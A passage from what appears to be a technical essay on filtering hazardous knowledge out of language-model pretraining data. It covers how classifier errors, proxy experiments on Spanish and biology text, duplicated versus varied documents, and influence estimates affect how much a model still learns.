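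**A few labelling mistakes.** If learning were proportional to the number of target tokens, letting a few of them through would have little effect. Rathi and Radford tested this in medicine, their harmless stand-in, by randomly flipping some of their best classifier's token labels. Flipping returned some medical tokens to training and hid some harmless ones. The classifier had agreed with the reference labels 89% of the time, so flipping a share *r* of its labels gives an error rate of

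1 − 0.89(1 − *r*) − 0.11*r*

Flipping 5% of the labels, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise. At first, small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further increases mattered less once the rate was high.

One would expect this if models learn most from their first exposures to a subject and less from each later one. But random flips may be a harsh test, because they scatter the returned tokens across every medical subject, while a real classifier's misses tend to cluster in a few.

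Shilov and colleagues found a similar effect with a different stand-in. They trained small models on simple stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep the models from learning Spanish. When the filter missed even a few Spanish samples, the models became much better at predicting Spanish.

The team also found a way to measure learning in tokens. They trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and measured each model's error on Spanish. The resulting curve shows how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach a given error.

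They used the curve to evaluate an alternative to filtering. During training, their method confines what the model learns from labelled Spanish text to a small set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero afterwards. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, yet the finished model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. An imperfect filter would have left in the same amount of unlabelled Spanish, so the difference came from the training method. A similar curve for weapons-related proxy knowledge would let a developer estimate from a token count how much a model would learn, at least for models and text like those used to draw the curve.

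In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. They labelled each article by its main subject, and biology articles held 3.7% of the tokens. Deleting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology removed more biology knowledge than deleting the biology articles alone. The model had evidently learned some biology from articles labelled as other subjects.

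It is unclear whether the hazardous text that filters miss matters more or less as models grow. Rathi and Radford's filters became more effective with scale by their compute-based measure. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and they warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from a few remaining samples.

### One protocol or a thousand

Two more invented corpora show what the different counts leave out. Each has a million documents and 1.352 billion tokens. The documents include 1,000 papers of 8,000 tokens, each containing a 300-token hazardous protocol. These are all copies of one paper in the copied corpus, but different papers with different protocols in the varied corpus.

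| Count | Copied corpus | Varied corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Document prevalence | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Token prevalence | 0.022% | 0.022% |
| Removed-token share | 0.59% | 0.59% |
| Different protocols | 1 | 1,000 |
| Exposures to each protocol in one pass | 1,000 | 1 |
| Hazardous tokens after removing duplicates | 300 | 300,000 |

The first three figures are enough to predict correctly that a perfect filter would delete the same amount of text from both corpora, but they don't show that a model trained on the copied corpus could learn only one protocol, or that it would have 1,000 chances to learn it.

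Later copies of a document would probably add much less than the first few. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, a model trained repeatedly on the same documents recalled their facts best after three to five passes, and then its recall collapsed. That model was trained only on those documents, so 1,000 copies spread through a large corpus might not have the same effect.

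Heavy duplication can also make a model worse in general. Fang and colleagues drew samples of equal size from one web corpus and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each. The model trained on a random sample scored 42% on MMLU, while the one trained on a sample that kept whole groups of duplicates together scored 25%, the score expected from guessing.

If a protocol's particular details are as hard to learn as trivia, a model trained on the varied corpus would usually fail to recall them, because it sees each protocol only once. But if all 1,000 protocols share a technique, the model would see that technique 1,000 times in different words, and might learn it better than from exact copies. The exposure count therefore depends on what the researcher treats as one fact. A researcher who counts exposures to each whole protocol would miss the repeated exposure to the shared technique, and one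 who counts different protocols would record 1,000 separate hazards even if they were slight variations on one method.

Influence estimates can also mislead in the copied corpus. Removing one of the 1,000 copies would change almost nothing, so each copy could have an influence close to zero, although together they taught the model the entire protocol. Yu and colleagues observed a related problem even with differently worded documents. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that one method found fell from about 90% to less than 10%.

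The two corpora also carry different risks if the filter makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier has a 90% chance of recognising any given protocol. In the varied corpus, it would miss about 100 of the 1,000. In the copied corpus, it would give identical papers identical scores, so it would catch every copy or miss them all. An average of 30,000 hazardous tokens would remain in either case, but the copied corpus would have a 10% chance of keeping all 300,000. If the developer removed duplicates first, a missed protocol would leave only 300 tokens.
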